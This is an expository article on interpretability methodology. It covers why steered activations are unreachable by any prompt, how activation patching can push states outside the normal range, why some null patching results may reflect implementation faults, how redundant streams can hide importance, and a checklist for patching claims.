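*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the state of every token, almost always produces a state that no prompt produces normally. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so their normal states are isolated points in a continuous space, and a steered state would have to land exactly on one of them to match. The proof treats the distance between a steered state and another prompt's normal state as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series around every point, so it is either zero everywhere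 or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. The paper shows that it is not zero everywhere, so the two states differ for all weights outside that set.

The result holds for a random steering vector and for the usual kind, the difference between the average states of two groups of prompts. If someone chooses a vector to force a match at one token, the match almost surely fails at the next. The proof has four main assumptions:

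- The MLPs use a real-analytic function such as GELU. The function $\max(0, x)$ does not qualify because of its bend at zero.
- The initial weights come from a continuous random distribution.
- Training takes a finite number of gradient steps.
- The model computes with exact real numbers. The proof doesn't cover rounding to a few bits, although the researchers saw the same pattern in a model with 4-bit weights.

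The theorem concerns only exact matches. A state that differs from a normal one by a billionth is also unreachable, but it would hardly mislead anyone. In tests on three small models, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its normal states failed on steered states at the first token. The steered states were therefore outside the set of normal states, but most were still closer to the original prompt's normal states than to those of any other prompt.

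A whole state copied from another run doesn't have this problem by itself, because a real prompt produced it, but the patched row of states usually does. The proof builds on an earlier result that, under the same assumptions, different prompts always give different states. The copied state can therefore come only from the source text up to its token, and the other states in the row only from the destination text. No prompt produces that combination, apart from special cases such as prompts that differ only in a patched last token. Requiring every patched run to be reachable would rule out almost all activation patching, so it is more useful to ask whether combining states in this way affects the conclusion.

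### Harmless and harmful departures

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily patching can produce states outside the normal range. Suppose the normal states fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the disc. Patching by coordinates will eventually produce a state outside the normal region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. The researchers also found that three common methods produced states measurably different from normal ones: adding a mean difference, reconstructing states with a sparse autoencoder (a network that re-expresses states as a few active features) and patching learned subspaces.

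A departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later computations. If a matrix $W$ reads the state and $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$, so adding $v$ doesn't change the output of $W$. The same applies when later layers use only the sign of a variable and the patch changes only its size. Whether a departure is harmless also depends on the claim. A change that doesn't affect the output can still alter a layer in between, which would undermine a claim about that layer.

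A departure is harmful if it produces the expected result through a part of the network that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues construct an example with three neurons, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative. Class A has two normal states and class B has two. The network answers "A" if the three outputs add up to more than zero:

| State | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
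|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch adds the difference between the average A state and the average B state, which changes both answers to "A". In the first case, however, the whole effect comes from neuron 3, which is inactive for every normal state. A researcher who looked only at the answers would miss this.

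The active neuron can also produce abnormal answers in other contexts. In an extended version of the example, another input can contribute to a third answer, C. At some values of that input, the patched network answers C, although no normal state would produce that answer. A patch that seems to work on one set of prompts may therefore fail on another.

Researchers can catch such cases by measuring how far patched states lie from normal ones, looking for neurons that are active only after the patch, and repeating the patch in varied contexts. They can also move the patched state back into the normal range to see whether the effect survives, which it does not in the example. Grant and colleagues reduced departures from the normal range by penalizing them when fitting the patched subspace. In a synthetic task, this made the learned subspaces work better on classes left out of the fitting. They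 stress that a smaller departure lowers the risk but does not remove it, and that there is not yet a general test to distinguish harmful departures from harmless ones.

### When a patch does nothing

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) reports a null result. Marín used 300 questions about financial, medical and transport rules, each with either a right or a wrong one-token answer appended. Marín patched states from the right-answer run into the wrong-answer run, one layer at a time, and measured the recovery of the right token's logit. In LLaMA-2 13B, the average recovery was −0.01 in the middle layers and −0.05 in the late layers. In Mistral 7B, the averages were 0.21 and 0.16.

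Marín leaves open whether many layers each contribute a little or a localised mechanism exists that single-layer patches miss. To decide between these explanations, Marín proposes patching several consecutive layers together and patching chosen directions.

The design, as described, suggests a third explanation for an average recovery near 0, which is that the patch was applied in the wrong place or the experiment differed from its description. The two runs contain the same text up to the appended token, so all earlier tokens have identical states. Replacing the appended token's state at any layer with its state from the right-answer run should therefore make the rest of the run match the right-answer run, so the recovery has to be 1 whatever the model computes.

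Marín excluded a third model, StableLM-2 1.6B, because its recovery was about 1 at every layer, including the first. Marín attributes this to the software storing states at one layer and inserting them at another. By the argument above, a correct patch would give a recovery of 1, so only the averages clearly above 1, such as 1.38 on one group of questions, indicate a fault. The near-zero averages support neither of Marín's explanations until the experiment reproduces the guaranteed result.

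The effects also varied widely around their averages. In LLaMA-2 13B, the standard deviation was about 0.96, nearly as large as the gap between the runs. Many individual patches must have moved the logit a long way, some up and some down. An average of zero can mean that no patch had an effect or that opposite effects cancelled, so a null result should come with the results for individual prompts.

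A correctly executed patch can still miss an effect if it is too narrow. In GPT-2 XL, for example, restoring MLP contributions had a clear effect only when researchers restored several layers together. But a wide enough patch always succeeds, because replacing every state in a layer reproduces the source run. A wide patch is therefore informative only if it leaves out enough of the layer that it could have failed, and if an equally wide patch with unrelated content works less well.

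Duplicated information can also produce a null result, as in an OR circuit. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, tested for duplication in a transformer that has four parallel residual streams instead of one. They zeroed two streams in a layer, restored one of them, and measured how much of the damage this undid:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}} \text{ with one stream restored}}{D_{\mathrm{KL}} \text{ with both streams zeroed}}$$

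Restoring one stream undid 58% to 84% of the damage on average across layers, depending on the pair. For streams 0 and 2, restoring either one undid about 75% or more. These two recoveries add up to about 155%, so the streams must overlap in what they can supply. Zeroing only one of them would have made it look less important than it is. A researcher can test two heads or two tokens in an ordinary transformer the same way, by disrupting both and then restoring each in turn.

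### A checklist for published claims

- The paper states the layer, the token, the replacement value and the measure of the effect.
- Patches that must succeed or fail by construction do so, and the claim does not rest on them.
- Random vectors or states from unrelated prompts, inserted at the same place, do not have the same effect.
- The result holds for both noising and denoising, or the paper explains the difference.
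- Any direction or location found by a search also works on prompts that the search did not use.
- If the patch replaces only part of a vector, the paper compares it with a patch of the whole vector and looks for components that become active only after the patch.
- Before calling a component unimportant, the researchers compare its direct and total effects and test for backups.
- A null result comes with its spread across prompts and with wider patches.
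- The conclusion concerns the states the researchers patched and the difference between their prompts. Claims about which weights store or compute something need separate evidence.
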